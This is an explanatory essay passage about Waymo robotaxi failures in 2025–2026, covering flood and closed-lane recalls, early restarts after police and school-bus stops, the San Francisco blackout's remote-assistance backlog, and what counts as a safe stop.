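On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

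The car had detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, since even a slow car can lose control in deep water. A more sensitive novelty detector would therefore probably not have helped.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can carry out a recall of this kind by changing their software or the conditions in which they may drive, without sending them back to a garage. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall report on May 6.

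Such restrictions let the company abstain for the whole fleet before any car reaches the water. The company must know where floods are likely, and a car may still encounter one elsewhere. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. The events up to June in the table below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. For the later events, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing for a further recall, 26E086.

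| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six separate events |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software and begins to resume freeway trips on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
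| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo says that in the seven cars in May, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failure to recognise the zone calls for better perception. But if a car recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid a fast truck, the system has weighed two dangers wrongly, and a novelty detector wouldn't correct that. Waymo doesn't say in the filing which cars had which fault.

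Cones are also familiar objects, so anomaly segmentation would probably not flag them. The car has to infer that the lane behind a row of cones is closed, even if that lane looks like any other.

In May, Elliot Slade was riding in a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone while police chased it. He told CBS News that he had seen construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

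The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The autumn incidents happened after all these changes.

One possible reason is that engineers base each fix on the failures they have already recorded. Like the examples in an "other" class, those failures may not cover new situations, such as a road crew placing its cones differently. The published accounts don't describe the autumn cases in enough detail to test this explanation. The cars may also have had more opportunities to make mistakes, since Waymo started freeway trips in Miami in May and in Austin in September.

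California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited another kind of incident when it imposed the ban. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol cars, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Lane closures by moving cars may be much rarer in training data than closures marked with cones.

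The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). To have it lifted, Waymo must show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

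Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On November 30, the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and still had no final remedy.

Waymo says that none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but 11 cases are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If the cases were independent, a collision risk as high as 24% per entry would still be consistent with this record.

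### Starting again too soon

Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, on the same day as the freeway recall, about a car that stopped correctly and then moved off. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives a fuller account. On May 8, an officer signalled the car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

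Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report from Austin that probably describes the same collision. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles per hour and slowed to yield when it detected the other car, which was following an officer's directions. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles had to be towed.

When the car moved off, a novelty score for the current image could have been low, because an intersection without an officer is a familiar sight. The reason to wait was the officer's earlier signal, which the car had to keep in memory until someone cancelled it.

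NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report's description of the defect mentions that Waymo designed the system to avoid impeding priority vehicles. A feature meant to prevent unnecessary waiting could therefore have contributed to the early starts.

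In both cases, the car needed a rule for when to stop abstaining as well as when to start. The laboratory monitors described earlier mostly have rules for raising an alarm but not for clearing it. If the rule for stopping is too strict, a car will block the intersection while it waits for a signal from an officer who has left.

Waymo completed its update for officers' signals on November 6, about six months after the crash. The school-bus remedy may not have worked. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened a recall query in November, and that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

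### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request remote assistance. A person elsewhere then looks at information from the car and answers a question or suggests what to do, while the automated system still does the driving.

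Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars also sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog delayed the answers. Some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area and told the cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in groups.

The delay developed gradually. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems, The Voice of San Francisco reports. As the blackout continued into the evening, they met more dark signals and requested more checks.

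Waymo apologised at the hearing. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company also said the surge in requests had slowed answers on its hotline for first responders. As a result, police officers and firefighters who wanted a car moved had trouble reaching someone who could help.

It is unclear how many cars stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo had not given a number. Local News Matters later wrote that over 1,500 of the vehicles became inoperable. That would be about half of the roughly 3,000 vehicles Waymo recalled nationwide in the same month, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars.

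First responders told the hearing that they had struggled to move the stalled cars, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the blackout an "operational management failure". The distinction is reasonable, since each car's request for confirmation may have been sensible by itself. But the software determined when the cars requested confirmation, so the company had to consider software and operations together.

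### Why the requests arrived together

Suppose 70 helpers can each handle one request a minute. If 700 requests arrive evenly over an hour, about 12 come in each minute, and each car gets its answer within about a minute. If all 700 arrive at once, the helpers need ten minutes to clear them. The average car then gets its answer after five and a half minutes, although the total work is the same.

These numbers are made up, but the staffing level may be close to the real one. *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall About Their Vehicles' Actions*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, mentions about 70 dispatchers at a call centre in the Philippines. It doesn't make clear how many of them were on duty during the blackout.

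The average rate of help requests may not reveal the danger of many cars requesting help at once. Suppose each of 700 cars requests help in one minute out of every 100. If the requests are independent, they will average seven per minute and almost never exceed 20. If a single cause triggers them all, there could be 99 minutes with no requests and then one minute with 700. Tests of a single car would show a 1% rate in both cases.

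Even a weak connection between the cars makes a large difference. If $n$ cars each ask with probability $p$ in a given minute, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of requests is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If 700 cars each have a 1% probability of making a request, the standard deviation of the number of requests is 2.6 when the cars are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between cars raises it to 22.

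Distribution shift creates such correlations because it affects many cars at once. The cars share the same software, so a change that makes one uncertain will probably make the others uncertain too. Only one car in the fleet may encounter a dark traffic signal on an ordinary day, but during a blackout there can be one at every corner. A threshold that produces a manageable number of requests in normal conditions can then produce far too many.

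Waiting cars can also create new requests, since a car stopped in an intersection may block the cars behind it, which then need help too. If each request causes half a new request on average, the original 700 requests grow to 1,400, and clearing them takes at least 20 minutes. If each one causes at least one more, the queue will not clear until conditions change.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that helpers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain.

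Smith also raises the possibility that the outage cut the wireless connection between the cars and the helpers. A car that relies on the phone network to reach a helper may lose that connection in the same emergency that makes it ask for help, and more staff would not solve this problem.

Whether a car should ask a person for help depends on how long the answer takes. Under Chow's rule, which weighs the harm of abstaining against the harm of an error, a question may be worthwhile if the answer comes in a few seconds but harmful if the car has to wait ten minutes in an intersection. A fleet could therefore make its cars ask less readily as the queue of questions grows, or have them move to a safe place before they ask.

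Waymo chose to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively. This is sensible because an outage affects many cars at once, and one message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate confirmation requests. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

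The cars will presumably now cross more dark signals without a person's confirmation. Waymo has not said how many of the confirmation requests on December 20 prevented a mistake. The checks added little safety if the helpers nearly always confirmed what the car planned to do, but if they often corrected the car, removing the checks could cause crashes during the next blackout.

If one lane closure on a freeway confuses several cars, their requests for remote assistance will probably also arrive together. Waymo's June remedy relied partly on better remote assistance for cars in construction zones, but seven cars had entered such zones on a single day in May.

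### What counts as a safe stop

SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not complete its trip. A level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, must be able to reach this condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a human driver to take over.

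Pulling into a parking space clearly meets the definition of a minimal risk condition, but stopping in the middle of an intersection may not. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum level of safety for the condition. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help belongs at level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification.

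California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and no operator takes control. A car could meet that requirement while blocking an intersection. The requirement also may not apply to a car that is waiting for confirmation, since it is debatable whether its technology has failed.

Stopping is also riskier when an emergency vehicle needs to get past. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. The city had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024, although a complaint doesn't establish that the car was at fault.

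A Waymo car in Dallas blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). A remote worker delayed moving the car by asking for an officer's identification. The account is a machine-written summary, so its details may be unreliable. Checking identification can stop a stranger from taking control of a car, but the delay is hard to justify when firefighters are waiting.

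Smith says first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. When a police officer moves a stranded car, the company saves money and the city loses the officer's time.

### Waymo's safety claims

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. If this is accurate, the benefit is large, and a few dozen failures in unusual conditions do not cancel it. Most driving is in ordinary conditions, so a car can have far fewer crashes than a person overall and still be worse at recognising a closed lane.

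In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* cites Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than six before the impact. That would have removed at least 87% of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

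Crash rates omit some of the harm robotaxis can cause. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may harm a patient by delaying treatment, even if nothing is hit. A company that judged its cars only by crashes could make them stop more often and appear to have made them safer, even while delays to emergency crews increased.

A robotaxi that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes Waymo describing its November recalls as "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology. California's regulator banned the cars from freeways without waiting for a collision, because they had entered zones where construction workers were present.
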